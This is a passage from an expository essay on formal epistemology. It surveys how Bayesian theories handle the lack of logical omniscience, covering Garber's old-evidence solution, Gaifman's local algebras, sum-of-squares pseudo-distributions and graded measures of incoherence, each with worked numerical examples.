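| | Lowest weight on both | Highest weight on both |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Only Maxwell's equations true (ruled out) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
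| Only Fresnel's laws true | 0.1 | 0 |
| Neither true | 0 | 0.1 |
| New credence in Maxwell's equations | 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86 | 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88 |
| New credence in Fresnel's laws | 0.7/0.7, or 1 | 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88 |

The student must therefore become slightly less confident in Maxwell's equations and much more confident in Fresnel's laws. Good and Dogramaci would both have let the student lower their confidence in Maxwell's equations to 0.7 and keep their confidence in Fresnel's laws unchanged, but this rule does not allow that.

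But a derivation can teach someone more than that one combination is false. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity implied a small shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. Astronomers had known about the shift for decades. Someone certain of it already gave zero credence to worlds where relativity is true and the shift doesn't occur, so ruling those worlds out would change nothing. Yet the derivation was a good reason to take the theory more seriously. Pettigrew therefore also lets people have credences in sentences of the form "H implies E" and learn them through ordinary conditional probability. How much their confidence in the theory rises then depends on how strongly they already connected its truth with its implying the shift, which the rule does not settle. If the physics student has a credence in "Maxwell's equations imply Fresnel's laws", the figures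 in the table may change too.

Another difficulty is that a sentence can be true in all the remaining worlds without the person noticing. Pettigrew denies this because the person's own thinking has ruled out all the others, and "This cannot happen without you realising it." But the student discussed earlier learned in different weeks that the Axiom of Choice and Zorn's lemma are each equivalent to the Well-Ordering Theorem, each week ruling out the worlds where one of these equivalences fails. The Axiom of Choice and Zorn's lemma then have the same truth value in every remaining world, even if the student has never connected them. Pettigrew's rule requires equal credence in the two, as Good's revised axiom did.

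Pettigrew could say that the student has not ruled out the remaining worlds until the student combines the two results. That would require an account of when a piece of reasoning rules out a world. Pettigrew leaves this account to others and suggests that Skipper and Bjerring may have supplied it.

### Counting the steps

Skipper and Bjerring represent a person's reasoning ability by n, the number of steps the person can take using a fixed set of inference rules. Sentence A n-entails sentence B if someone can get from A to B in at most n steps. Suppose the only rule lets people infer either half of an "and" sentence. Then "A and B" 1-entails A, but "(A and B) and (A and B)" does not, because getting to A takes two steps. A person may therefore be able to make each of two inferences but not both in sequence, which is how the model avoids the argument from easy steps.

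The model allows worlds that contain any set of sentences, however incomplete or contradictory. A person's credence in A is the total weight of the worlds that contain A. To reason for n steps, the person takes each world that is not already logically perfect and adds sentences that follow from its contents within n steps. The weights stay the same. Skipper and Bjerring prove three main results:

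- If A n-entails B and a person has a credence of x in A, then some n-step course of reasoning will give them a credence of at least x in B.
- If someone can prove A from no premises in n steps, then some n-step course of reasoning will make them certain of A.
- If A n-entails B, then some n-step course of reasoning will give a person a conditional credence of 1 in B given A.

For example, a person who is 70 percent confident of rain can become at least 70 percent confident of "rain or snow" in one step. If the derivation of Fresnel's laws from Maxwell's equations takes 40 steps, the physics student can reach a credence of at least 0.9 in Fresnel's laws by completing it, but the first result does not guarantee this for a student who stops after ten steps.

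The number n measures the length of a proof, not the difficulty of finding it. In the model, a theorem with a fifty-step proof is therefore within reach of anyone who can take fifty steps, even if nobody knows which steps to take.

Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that the model describes what people can infer, not what they should. Skipper and Bjerring mostly accept this. They cite Harman's warning about clutter and add that nobody expects a formal theory of evidence to list the experiments a person ought to perform. That is fair, but the model then shows only that Kelly could have realized she was in danger, while Dogramaci's rules require her to realize it.

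Reasoning in this model also only adds sentences to worlds, and never discards a world that turns out to contain a contradiction. If the physics student starts with a credence of 0.3 that Fresnel's laws are false, it stays at 0.3 after the derivation, even though the credence that they are true has risen to at least 0.9. Similarly, Lucas's proof could make a mathematician certain that 2^67 − 1 is not prime without making them any less confident that it is prime.

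## Keeping coherence within a limited set of sentences or proofs

Pettigrew allows credences in sentences of the form "H implies E", so that a derivation can raise someone's confidence in a theory. *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (Garber, 1983) introduced such sentences much earlier. It keeps the probability axioms and applies them to a language too small to show why one sentence implies another. Haim Gaifman later limited the sentences that a proof may use. Computer scientists have since defined credences that agree with every proof up to a chosen level of complexity, although these credences may violate the ordinary axioms.

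### The problem of old evidence

Garber was answering an objection by the philosopher Clark Glymour. On the standard account, evidence E supports a theory H if learning E raises the probability of H. But scientists often argue from facts they have long known, as Newton did with Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Einstein did with the shift in Mercury's orbit. If E is already certain, then P(H | E) = P(H), just as P(A | T) = P(A) for a theorem T. Old evidence therefore seems unable to support a new theory.

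Garber answers that Einstein learned in 1915 that the theory implied the shift. If someone designs a hypothesis to account for a known fact, and knows from the start that it will, the fact should not make them more confident in it. A logically omniscient scientist would always be in this position, because they would see everything a theory implies as soon as they thought of it. Many philosophers had accepted omniscience as a simplification that left only mathematical learning unexplained. Garber argues that it also undermines the account of how scientists learn about the world.

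Good's dynamic probability does not help with old evidence. His 1977 rule sets P(E | H) to 1 once a person has seen that H implies E, but when E is old evidence, P(E | H) is already 1, so the rule changes nothing. Garber also objects that Good has a person who learns a fact update by conditional probability, but lets a person who learns an implication restore coherence in any way they like. Garber sees no reason for this difference, since not knowing the smallest prime above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress has.

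### Garber's small language

Garber compares the probability axioms to a hand-held calculator used on one problem at a time, and rejects the picture of a scientific robot that can handle every statement in science. For Einstein's problem, the language might contain only H (general relativity is true), E (Mercury's orbit shifts as observed) and "H implies E". Garber treats each as a unit with no internal structure, much as people can bet on "it will rain" without mentioning water vapour.

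The possible states are the eight ways of assigning true or false to the three sentences H, E and "H implies E". "H implies E" is false in four of them, so the axioms allow a credence below 1 in it, even if it is a theorem. The person must still be certain of every tautology in the language, such as "H or not-H", but can identify these with an eight-row truth table.

So far "H implies E" is only a label. Garber gives it some meaning by adding a condition for all sentences A and B:

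P(A and B and "A implies B") = P(A and "A implies B")

This means a person gives no credence to states in which A is true, A implies B, and B is false. Someone who is certain that A implies B must therefore have at least as much credence in B as in A. Someone who is certain that A implies both B and not-B must give A a credence of 0. Garber proves that the condition does not require omniscience. Even in a language with infinitely many basic sentences, a coherent person can satisfy it and have a credence strictly between 0 and 1 in every implication except the claim that a tautology implies a contradiction, which must have a credence of 0.

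The person can now learn "H implies E" by conditioning on it, like any other fact. In Garber's numerical example, E is certain from the start.

| State | Credence before | Credence after learning that H implies E |
|---|---|---|
| H is true and implies E | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| H is true and does not imply E | 0.1 | 0 |
| H is false and implies E | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| H is false and does not imply E | 0.5 | 0 |

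The credence in H rises from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, although the person learned nothing new about Mercury. It rises because the person thought H more likely to imply E if H was true (0.3/0.4 = 0.75) than if H was false (0.1/0.6, or about 0.17). Garber shows that the credence rises exactly when this condition holds. If the four starting credences had been 0.16, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.36, the credence in H would have stayed at 0.4, and other starting credences would have made it fall.

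The system therefore permits Einstein's confidence to rise but does not explain why it should. A natural explanation is that a true theory of gravity ought to predict the planets' motions correctly, whereas a false one would do so only by luck. Garber notes that this explanation would not apply to a biological hypothesis and Kepler's laws, and he could not find an illuminating general description of the cases in which people should expect a rise. Glymour agreed that discovering a connection between theory and evidence is what matters, but he thought the interesting question was which connections count, and degrees of belief were at best a by-product.

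Garber's condition also puts very little constraint on what "implies" means. It would hold just as well if "A implies B" merely meant "A and B". One could add rules, for example that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Garber points out that each added rule leaves the person less freedom and brings them closer to omniscience.

For the millionth digit of pi, the language might contain ten sentences, one for each possible digit. If these sentences have no internal structure, several of them are true together in some states, so a credence of 0.2 in each is coherent. To exclude this, the person has to build in the fact that exactly one of the ten is true. The person decides how much of the mathematics to include, and the axioms apply only to that part. The system also can't represent a half-finished calculation unless the person adds a sentence for each intermediate result.

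### Gaifman's local algebras

Holding people responsible only for short proofs, instead of hiding the structure of mathematical sentences, fails for a reason Gaifman explains in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). Suppose the limit is 100 lines, and one 60-line proof leads from A to B and another from B to C. The person must then have P(A) ≤ P(B) and P(B) ≤ P(C), so P(A) ≤ P(C), even though the two proofs together have 120 lines. As in the argument from easy steps, joining more short proofs extends the requirement to any theorem, provided the person has credences in the sentences where the proofs meet.

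Gaifman limits the sentences instead. The person has credences only in a chosen finite set of sentences, which Gaifman calls a local algebra, and a proof counts only if it is local, meaning that every line of it is in the set. If all the lines of the two 60-line proofs are in the set, the joined proof is also local, so the person is explicitly responsible for it. If B is not in the set, neither proof is local, and the person has no credence in B to connect A with C.

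The credences must meet four conditions, which apply to sentences in the set:

1. No credence is negative.
2. If A has a local proof, the credence in A is 1.
3. If a local proof shows that A and B are equivalent, they have the same credence.
4. If a local proof shows that A and B exclude each other, the credence in "A or B" is the credence in A plus the credence in B.

In the standard theory, the third condition follows from the others, but the derivation uses sentences and proofs that a limited set may not contain.

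Hacking's rule made the axioms depend on what a person knows, and such knowledge is hard to define. A local proof is easier to identify, because a computer can start with the axioms in the set, apply the rules of inference, keep any results that are also in the set, and stop when a round adds nothing new. With 1,000 sentences this takes at most 1,000 rounds. The proof that no algorithm can supply coherent credences in arithmetic does not rule out this procedure, because the set is finite.

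For the digit of pi, the set might contain the ten possible answers and a short proof that exactly one is right, but none of the calculation. The ten credences can then be 0.1 each, as under Hacking's rule. If the person adds the whole calculation to the set, the credence that the digit is 1 must be 1 and the other nine must be 0. On this account, thinking enlarges the set, and Gaifman accepts that credences shift with context in this way. The four conditions apply before and after each enlargement, but if several new assignments of credences satisfy them, they do not determine which one should replace the old.

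Limited coherence requirements also allow some very strange opinions. If Mersenne's set contained "2^67 − 1 is prime" but no facts about its factors, he could coherently give that sentence any credence from 0 to 1. He would need some other reason to prefer one credence, such as how common primes are.

### Testing a large number for primality

Gaifman's main example concerns a fast test for prime numbers. In the version Michael Rabin published in 1980, a computer picks a random whole number below an odd number n and does a short calculation with it. A prime n always passes, while a composite n passes with at most a quarter of the numbers below it. For example, 9 passes with 1 and 8 but fails with 2 through 7.

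Suppose n has about 869 digits. Roughly one odd number in 1,000 of that size is prime, so a person who knows nothing else about n might start with a probability of 1/1000 that it is prime. The computer then runs the test ten times with independent random picks, and n passes every time. If n is composite, the probability of this is at most 4^−10, or about one in 1,050,000. If n is prime, the probability is 1. Using conditional probability,

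P(n is prime | ten passes) ≥ 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 4^−10) ≈ 0.99905

This is slightly more than 1 − 2^−10, which is about 0.99902.

The probability that a composite number passes the test is at most 4^−10. People often quote this figure as the probability that the test has made a mistake, but someone looking at a number that has passed wants the probability that it is composite. Among a billion odd numbers of this size, about a million are prime and all of them pass, while about 999 million are composite and, on average, at most 953 of them pass. As many as one in 1,050 of the numbers that pass could therefore be composite, about a thousand times the quoted figure.

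If the starting probability that a candidate is prime were only one in a billion, the same calculation would allow up to 99.9 percent of the numbers that passed ten tests to be composite. In practice the test does much better than these figures suggest, because most large composite numbers pass with far fewer than a quarter of the possible picks. Any odd composite number has at most a 4^−10 chance of passing all ten tests, but that isn't the probability that this particular n is composite.

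The standard theory does not allow the calculation, because it assigns "n is prime" a probability of 0 or 1 from the start. The set of sentences in a local algebra can contain "n is prime", the results of the ten tests and the theorem about a quarter of the numbers, but no proof that settles whether n is prime. The probability of 0.99905 is then coherent within that set.

The starting probability of 1/1000 still depends on what the person has noticed about n. Suppose they add its digits and find that it is not a multiple of 3. Among odd numbers of this size that are not multiples of 3, about one in 667 is prime. The limit on the probability that n is composite then falls from about one in 1,050 to about one in 1,600, even though n's digits already implied what the person learned.

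### Memory, bets and decisions

Seidenfeld and colleagues object that people's actual limits need not match the boundary of any such system. Someone may remember that the seventh decimal of pi is 6 but not remember the sixth. If the set includes the ordinary calculation of the seventh decimal, it also includes the sixth, so this person ought to be certain that the sixth is 2. Gaifman could leave out the calculation and add "the seventh decimal is 6" as an extra axiom. But the set would then record what the person happens to remember, which no general account of limited reasoning would predict.

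Their other objection is that the guarantee against a sure loss doesn't apply to the way a bet is actually settled. A person with credences of 0.1 in each digit is safe from a Dutch book if all ten digits count as possible outcomes, including the nine that arithmetic rules out. But an actual bet on the millionth digit pays according to the calculated digit, which isn't 7, so a ticket on 7 is certain to lose. If only local proofs could settle the bet, it would never be settled, because none of them shows which digit is right.

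Seidenfeld and colleagues add that none of these proposals includes a theory of decision. A person could value a guess at the digit in the usual way, by multiplying local credences by utilities. It is less clear how they should value doing the calculation first, since that would change the set on which their credences are defined.

### Beliefs that pass every simple test

De Finetti allowed a person to leave some quantities without a value. Seidenfeld and colleagues explain that, in his 1974 theory, someone who has prices for tickets on A and on B must be able to price any weighted sum of the two, but can have no price for a ticket on "A and B". Boaz Barak and other computer scientists go further by assigning values only to fairly simple quantities and checking them only against fairly simple proofs. Barak's talk *Computational Bayesianism, Sums of Squares, and Unicorns* describes the aim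 as measuring "computational uncertainty", which arises when someone has all the relevant information in a form that is hard to use.

The blog post *A different type of pseudo* (Windows on Theory, 2015) considers a long logical formula that is true in just one row of its truth table. It consists of many short clauses, each of which must clearly be true. The formula determines whether its seventh letter is true, but finding the row may be very hard. An ordinary probability distribution that gives every clause probability 1 has to put all its weight on the one row where they are all true. It therefore gives the seventh letter a probability of 0 or 1, even though 0.6 would be a natural probability for a reasoner who hasn't found the row.

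To avoid this, the theory drops the requirement that an actual distribution over rows must lie behind the values. It represents each letter by a variable x that is 1 or −1, and facts about several letters by polynomials, which are sums of products of the variables. The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any of its terms, so x₁x₂ has degree 2. Someone with an ordinary distribution could calculate the expected value of every polynomial. Barak and Steurer, in *Sum-of-Squares Proofs and the Quest toward Optimal Algorithms*, define a pseudo-expectation of degree d, for an even number d, as an assignment of values to all polynomials of degree at most d that meets these conditions:

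1. The value of the constant 1 is 1.
2. The value of a weighted sum of polynomials is the same weighted sum of their values.
3. The square of any polynomial of degree at most d/2 has a value of 0 or more.

For variables that are always 1 or −1, the assignment must also treat x² as 1 wherever it occurs. The expected values of an ordinary distribution meet all these conditions, but so do some assignments that match no ordinary distribution. A pseudo-distribution is the imaginary distribution that would produce the assigned values, and it may give some rows negative "probabilities".

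### A triangle with too many cut edges

Suppose we put each corner of a triangle in one of two groups, and count an edge as cut if its ends are in different groups. At least two corners must share a group, so we can cut at most two of the three edges.

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be 1 or −1 according to the side each corner is on. The product x₁x₂ is −1 if the edge between those corners is cut and 1 if it is not, so (1 − x₁x₂)/2 counts a cut edge as 1 and an uncut edge as 0. Suppose we assign an expected value of 0 to each variable and −1/2 to each of the three products. Each edge then has an expected count of (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75, for a total of 2.25 over the three edges.

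No ordinary distribution can average more than the maximum of 2, but these values pass every test of degree 2. For any numbers a, b, c and k, the value of the square of k + ax₁ + bx₂ + cx₃ is

k² + a² + b² + c² − ab − ac − bc = k² + ½[(a − b)² + (a − c)² + (b − c)²]

which is never negative. The next table gives the weights that produce these values, with each split counted once whichever way round the two sides are.

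| Split | Edges cut | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| All three corners together | 0 | −1/8 |
| Corner 1 alone | 2 | 3/8 |
| Corner 2 alone | 2 | 3/8 |
| Corner 3 alone | 2 | 3/8 |

The weights add up to 1 and give an average of 9/8 × 2 = 2.25 cut edges. A test of degree 2 misses the negative weight because no square of degree 2 isolates the case in which all three corners are on the same side. The polynomial (1 + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)/4 is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. Its square has degree 4 and would have an average of −1/8, so a test of degree 4 rejects the assignment. Princeton's *The Sum-of-Squares Method homework 1* states the more general result that degree 4, unlike degree 2, gives the exact maximum cut for edges that form a single ring of any length.

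A person who priced tickets by the degree-2 values would pay 75 cents apiece for three tickets, each of which pays $1 if a different edge is cut. They would spend $2.25 and get back at most $2. These prices violate ordinary coherence but satisfy the weaker degree-2 version.

### Proofs and pseudo-distributions

The name "sum of squares" comes from a simple way of proving inequalities. Since (a − b)² cannot be negative, ab is at most a²/2 + b²/2. The same method shows that nobody can cut all three edges of the triangle. If all three products were −1, the square of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ would be 3 + 2 × (−3) = −3, which is impossible.

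In general, suppose someone wants to show that the equations P₁ = 0, …, Pₘ = 0 have no solution. A sum-of-squares refutation of degree d is an identity

−1 = S + Q₁P₁ + … + QₘPₘ

in which S is a sum of squares and no term on the right has a degree above d. At a solution, every Pᵢ would be 0 and the right side would be at least 0, so it could not equal −1.

Barak and Steurer set out a theorem that connects these proofs with pseudo-distributions. If the equations keep the variables within fixed bounds, as x² = 1 does, then there is either a refutation of degree d or a pseudo-distribution of degree d that satisfies the equations, but not both. A pseudo-distribution satisfies the equations if the product of each Pᵢ with any polynomial has the value 0 whenever that product has degree at most d. The two cannot exist together, because taking the value of both sides of the refutation would make −1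 equal to a number that is 0 or more. The proof that one of them must exist relies on separating a suitable convex set from a point outside it with a plane.

The triangle illustrates both sides of the theorem. The square of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is 3 plus twice the sum of the three products. Since the square cannot be negative, that sum is at least −1.5. This is a degree-2 proof that at most 2.25 edges are cut. The pseudo-distribution reaches exactly 2.25, so no degree-2 proof can give a smaller upper bound.

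Limiting the degree of proofs avoids the problem that Gaifman found with limiting their length. If one proof of degree d shows that q − p is never negative and another shows that r − q is never negative, adding them shows that r − p is never negative. The combined proof also has degree d, however many such proofs we add. Multiplying inequalities can raise the degree, but a pseudo-distribution does not have to satisfy the result once its degree exceeds the limit.

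### What a computer can find

The conditions also give a practical algorithm. For a fixed degree, they amount to linear equations plus the requirement that a certain table of values never gives a square a negative value. Semidefinite programming, a standard optimization method, can solve such problems efficiently. *Sum of Squares Upper Bounds, Lower Bounds, and Open Questions* (Barak, 2014) states that the algorithm returns either a pseudo-distribution or a proof that no solution exists, in time at most n raised to a fixed multiple of the degree, where n is the number of variables.

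For 100 variables that each equal 1 or −1, a pseudo-distribution of degree 2 needs 5,051 values, one of degree 4 needs about 4.1 million, and one of degree 6 needs about 1.3 billion. The full truth table has 2^100 rows. Raising the degree makes the values more reliable. With n variables, the method can refute any equation that has no solution in 1s and −1s once the degree reaches 2n, but by then the work is comparable to checking every row.

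The degree therefore measures how much thinking has gone into a set of beliefs. Good's dynamic probability had no such measure. Barak and Steurer's lecture notes, *Proofs, beliefs, and algorithms through the lens of sum-of-squares* (2016), illustrate this with a random network that contains a hidden clique, a group of points all connected to one another. At first the algorithm gives every point the same value. As it spends more time and makes the values consistent with more powerful proofs, they converge on the hidden clique, although the algorithm receives no new information about the network.

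The University of Washington's *Lecture 12* (2025) applies these values outside the study of belief, to robust statistics, which tries to estimate quantities such as an average when some of the data are corrupt. It also warns that finding actual solutions to polynomial constraints is still hard in the worst case.

### The choice of proofs and values

The theory leaves open why a limited reasoner should use sums of squares rather than another kind of proof. Windows on Theory is deliberately vague about how to model a bounded observer in general and offers sums of squares as one concrete candidate. Barak hopes that for some interesting class of problems no algorithm of similar speed can do better. The values would then represent what any efficient reasoner could believe. He does not expect this for problems with a special algebraic structure, such as factoring whole numbers, so the method is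 a poor model of Mersenne's ignorance about 2^67 − 1.

The sum-of-squares method can fail on problems that are easy to solve another way. Suppose each equation in a system gives the product of three variables as 1 or −1. Eliminating variables one at a time, as in school algebra, shows whether the equations contradict one another, and a computer can do this quickly for thousands of variables. Dima Grigoriev proved in 2001 that for some contradictory systems of this form, a sum-of-squares refutation needs a degree proportional to the number of variables. At any lower degree, there are pseudo-distributions that satisfy all the equations, although no real solution exists. An observer with very modest computing power could still find the contradiction by elimination. These equations therefore don't fit the interpretation in Barak's *SOS Lecture 3*, which treats failures of the method as cases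 where limited computing power greatly affects what an observer knows.

The conditions also rarely single out one set of values. In the triangle, we got −1/2 for each product because we wanted as many cut edges as possible. Without that goal, x₁x₂ could have any value from −1 to 1 at degree 2, and a person who assigned each corner to a side by tossing a fair coin would give it 0. For the long formula, a computer can find the smallest and largest probabilities that the seventh letter can have at a given degree. If these are 0.2 and 0.9, then 0.3 and 0.6 are both permissible, and the person needs another rule to choose between them.

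## Accepting incoherence and measuring how bad it is

Hacking, Garber and Gaifman each limit what the axioms require, so that a credence of 0.1 that an uncomputed digit of pi has a particular value can count as coherent. Seidenfeld and colleagues doubt that Gaifman's limits match what people remember. They keep the axioms unchanged and count that credence as incoherent. They think a useful theory should help people in this position by measuring how incoherent they are and showing them how to make new judgments without becoming more so. Christensen and Smithies also accept that everybody is incoherent. The axioms alone can't measure how incoherent someone is, because they only sort credences into coherent and incoherent.

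### Three rates of incoherence

The size of a guaranteed loss is a poor measure of incoherence, since an opponent who doubles every bet doubles the loss while the reasoner's credences stay the same. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, therefore divide the loss by the size of the bets. Whoever buys a one-dollar ticket at a price p can lose p, and whoever sells it can lose 1 − p. This suggests three ways to measure size:

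- The rate of loss divides by the most the reasoner could lose on each bet, added up over all the bets.
- The rate of profit divides by the most the opponent could lose on each bet, added up in the same way.
- The neutral rate divides by the number of tickets.

The opponent chooses which tickets to trade and how many of each, and the reasoner's rate of incoherence is the highest ratio the opponent can reach.

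Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and a reasoner prices a one-dollar ticket on each at 50 cents. The opponent sells the reasoner all three for $1.50 and later pays out $1, so the reasoner loses 50 cents. The reasoner could have lost 50 cents on each ticket, or $1.50 in all, so the rate of loss is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. The opponent could also have lost 50 cents on each ticket, so the rate of profit is 1/3 too. There are three one-dollar tickets, so the neutral rate is 0.5/3, or 1/6.

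The next table adds two other sets of prices that also total $1.50, and gives the opponent's best choice of tickets for each rate.

| Prices | Rate of loss | Neutral rate | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1/3, with all three | 1/6, with all three | 1/3, with all three |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 | 1/3, with all three | 1/6, with all three | 3/7, with the first two |
| 0.6, 0.8, 0.1 | 1/3, with all three | 1/5, with the first two | 2/3, with the first two |

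In the last row, the opponent makes a sure profit of 40 cents by selling the first two tickets, which bring in $1.40 and require a payout of at most $1. Selling the third ticket brings in another 10 cents, and the maximum payout is still $1, so the sure profit rises to 50 cents. The rate of loss goes up because the reasoner risks only the extra 10 cents and is sure to lose it. The rate of profit goes down because the opponent has to risk another 90 cents. The neutral rate also goes down, because the third ticket adds only 10 cents of profit while the first two averaged 20 cents each. Which bets best expose a reasoner's incoherence, and which of two reasoners is more incoherent, can therefore depend on which rate is used.

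The rates also apply to people who have never stated a credence. Suppose a statistician must decide from one measurement whether a quantity is 0 or 1, and both mistakes are equally bad. However precise the instrument is, the statistician uses a test that rejects 0 in 5 percent of the cases where the quantity is 0. If the instrument's typical error is 1, this test is best only for someone whose credence that the quantity is 0 is about 0.76. If the error is 2, that credence must be about 0.67. The quantity is the same either way, so the two credences conflict, and an opponent can profit by offering to swap tests. Schervish and colleagues calculate that the rate of loss can reach 0.083, or about 8 cents for every dollar the statistician risks.

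### Measuring the distance from an unknown truth

Two of the rates can't distinguish a good price from a bad one when the bet is on a digit of pi. If the digit is not 7, a person who pays 10 cents for a ticket on 7 loses everything they risked, and so does a person who pays 90 cents, so both have a rate of loss of 1. Their opponent risks nothing, so the rate of profit is infinite in both cases. Only the neutral rate differs, at 0.1 for the first person and 0.9 for the second. As Schervish and colleagues point out, the neutral rate for a quantity with a fixed value is the distance between the price and that value.

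The person cannot calculate this distance without knowing the digit. Their own estimate of it would be a bad guide, because plain distance favors exaggerated credences, as it did in the accuracy argument. Someone with a credence of 0.1 that the digit is 7 expects that credence to have a distance of 0.18, but expects a credence of 0 to have a distance of only 0.1.

The neutral rate also gives odd results when a person has several credences. If she has a credence of 0.1 in each of the ten digits, the opponent does best by buying only the ticket on the true digit, which costs 10 cents and pays a dollar, so the rate is 0.9. Ten credences of 0.5 add up to 5, which anyone can see is worse without calculating anything, yet their rate is only 0.5.

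Schervish and colleagues also consider dividing by the largest single bet instead of the total, which removes this anomaly. The opponent can then trade a ticket on every digit at once, which gives rates of 1.8 for the credences of 0.1 and 5 for the credences of 0.5. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, prefer this version for a related reason. If a person has credence 0 in even one tautology, dividing by the total gives the maximum rate, whatever their other credences are.

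In the version with the largest bet, if no ticket may pay more than a dollar, the largest loss that an opponent can guarantee equals the distance from the person's credences to the nearest coherent ones. De Bona and Staffel report this theorem for any finite set of credences in sentences of propositional logic. The distance is the sum of the changes in the individual credences. The person with credences of 0.6 in both heads and tails, who stood to lose 20 cents, has to change them by a total of 0.2 to become coherent.

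### Adding a credence without adding incoherence

People constantly form new opinions, and most can't make all their old ones coherent first. Suppose the reasoner who priced each of the three outcomes at 50 cents is offered a new ticket that pays nothing if the first happens, $1 if the second does and $2 if the third does. A natural price is the sum of the payoffs weighted by the reasoner's credences, or 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = $1.50. Seidenfeld and colleagues call this sum a pseudo-expectation, a term unrelated to the pseudo-distributions of the sum-of-squares method.

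The new ticket pays the same as one ticket on the second outcome plus two on the third, which the reasoner was already willing to buy for $1.50. The new price therefore cannot help an opponent force a loss that the old prices did not allow. The reasoner also risks $1.50 either way, so the rate of loss stays at 1/3. Schervish and colleagues give a formula for all the prices that leave this rate unchanged, which in this case run from $0.50 to $1.50. If the three credences had added up to 1, the weighted sum would have been the only such price. A reasoner who is already incoherent has more choice, because a new mistake need not raise the rate of loss that the old ones already allow.

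The result holds for the rate of loss if the credences add up to more than 1, the new ticket's lowest payoff is zero, and the weighted sum is no more than the ticket's highest payoff. If the credences were 0.2 each, the weighted sum would be $0.60. That price would leave the rate of profit unchanged but raise the rate of loss. Only prices from $0.80 to $1.20 would keep the rate of loss the same. The neutral rate can also rise, because the new ticket counts as one bet while the equivalent package counts as three.

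With De Bona and Staffel's measure, a person can always find a credence to add that doesn't make them more incoherent. To do so, the person takes one of the nearest coherent assignments and uses the credence that fits it. For the three outcomes at 0.5, the nearest coherent assignments include 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and also 1/3 each. The person can therefore add a credence in "the first or the second" of either 1, which fits the former, or 2/3, which fits the latter.

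The same idea extends to learning. In De Bona and Staffel's example, Jane and Clara both have a credence of 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "B but not A", 0.9 in B and 0.1 in not-B. The first two should add up to the third, so an opponent can be sure of winning 10 cents from either Jane or Clara. Jane plans to have a credence of 0.5 in A if she learns B, and Clara plans on 0.3. Jane's plan adds nothing to the sure loss, while Clara's raises it from 10 cents to 23. Planning on any credence between 4/9 and 5/9 would also add nothing. For coherent people, the only plan that adds no loss is the standard one, which uses conditional probabilities.

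De Bona and Staffel do not offer this as advice that people can directly follow. Finding the nearest coherent credences requires knowing which combinations of sentences logic rules out, and a limited reasoner often doesn't know this. The weighted sum has a narrower guarantee, but it has the advantage of requiring only multiplication and addition.

### Learning from random samples

Seidenfeld and colleagues want their theory to allow learning from computation, and random sampling is a good example. Suppose someone remembers that the chance of a random point in a circle landing in the inscribed square is either 2/π (about 0.637) or π/4 (about 0.785), but not which. (The answer is 2/π; π/4 is the chance that a random point in a square lands in its inscribed circle.) Their credence is 0.3 in the first answer and 0.9 in the second. Unlike the Statistician with the Stooge, they know what region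 they are sampling, so they cannot pretend to be coherent.

They draw random points and apply the rule for conditional probability to each credence separately. A point inside the square multiplies the odds on 2/π by 0.637/0.785, or about 0.81, and a point outside multiplies them by 0.363/0.215, or about 1.69. The odds on π/4 are multiplied by the reciprocals of these factors.

| | Credence in 2/π | Credence in π/4 | Sum | Total distance from the truth |
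|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.300 | 0.900 | 1.200 | 1.600 |
| If the first point is inside | 0.258 | 0.917 | 1.175 | 1.660 |
| If the first point is outside | 0.421 | 0.842 | 1.262 | 1.421 |
| After 100 points, 64 of them inside | 0.991 | 0.035 | 1.026 | 0.044 |

As the number of points grows, the credence in 2/π approaches 1 and the credence in π/4 approaches 0, with probability 1. The neutral rate therefore approaches 0, even though the person started out incoherent. This requires the draws to be independent and the person to assign the right chances to each draw under each answer. The true answer must also be among the candidates and start with a credence above 0, and the false answer must start with a credence below 1.

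The first few draws can increase incoherence. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (Babic 2021) shows that Bayesian updating can make an incoherent person more or less incoherent, depending on which data they happen to see, and objects that comparisons of rationality should not depend so much on luck. In one example from the table, the person can see that the two credences ought to add up to 1, but a first point outside the square moves the sum further from 1 while bringing the credences closer to the truth.

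No number of draws guarantees the right answer either. With 100 points, the sample wrongly favours π/4 in about one run in twenty. The person can at least calculate that risk, which isn't possible for values that are computable only in the limit. But the method needs a random experiment that bears on the mathematical question, with known chances under each possible answer, and nobody had one for Fermat's Last Theorem.

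### Why it might be better to be nearly coherent

Julia Staffel and Glauber De Bona have tried to show what a person gains by becoming less incoherent without becoming fully coherent. Their main theorem, in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (De Bona and Staffel, 2017), is that an incoherent person who moves their credences any part of the way in a straight line towards the nearest coherent ones becomes less incoherent and also more accurate in every possible world. The theorem assumes a measure of error that is continuous, strictly proper and convex, and that adds up the errors sentence by sentence. Convex means that each further step away from the truth adds at least as much error as the step before. Squared distance meets all these conditions. The notion of distance used to find the nearest coherent credences must also match the measure of error.

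Suppose a person has credence 0.6 in heads and 0.6 in tails. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. Moving halfway, to 0.55 each, lowers the total squared error from 0.52 to 0.505 however the coin lands, so the person becomes more accurate without becoming fully coherent.

The theorem covers only this kind of move. De Bona and Staffel say that reducing incoherence and increasing accuracy are compatible but not equivalent aims, and a person who becomes less incoherent in some other way may become less accurate. For the digit of pi, the theorem is true but unhelpful, since it implies only that people become more accurate by moving towards the correct answer.

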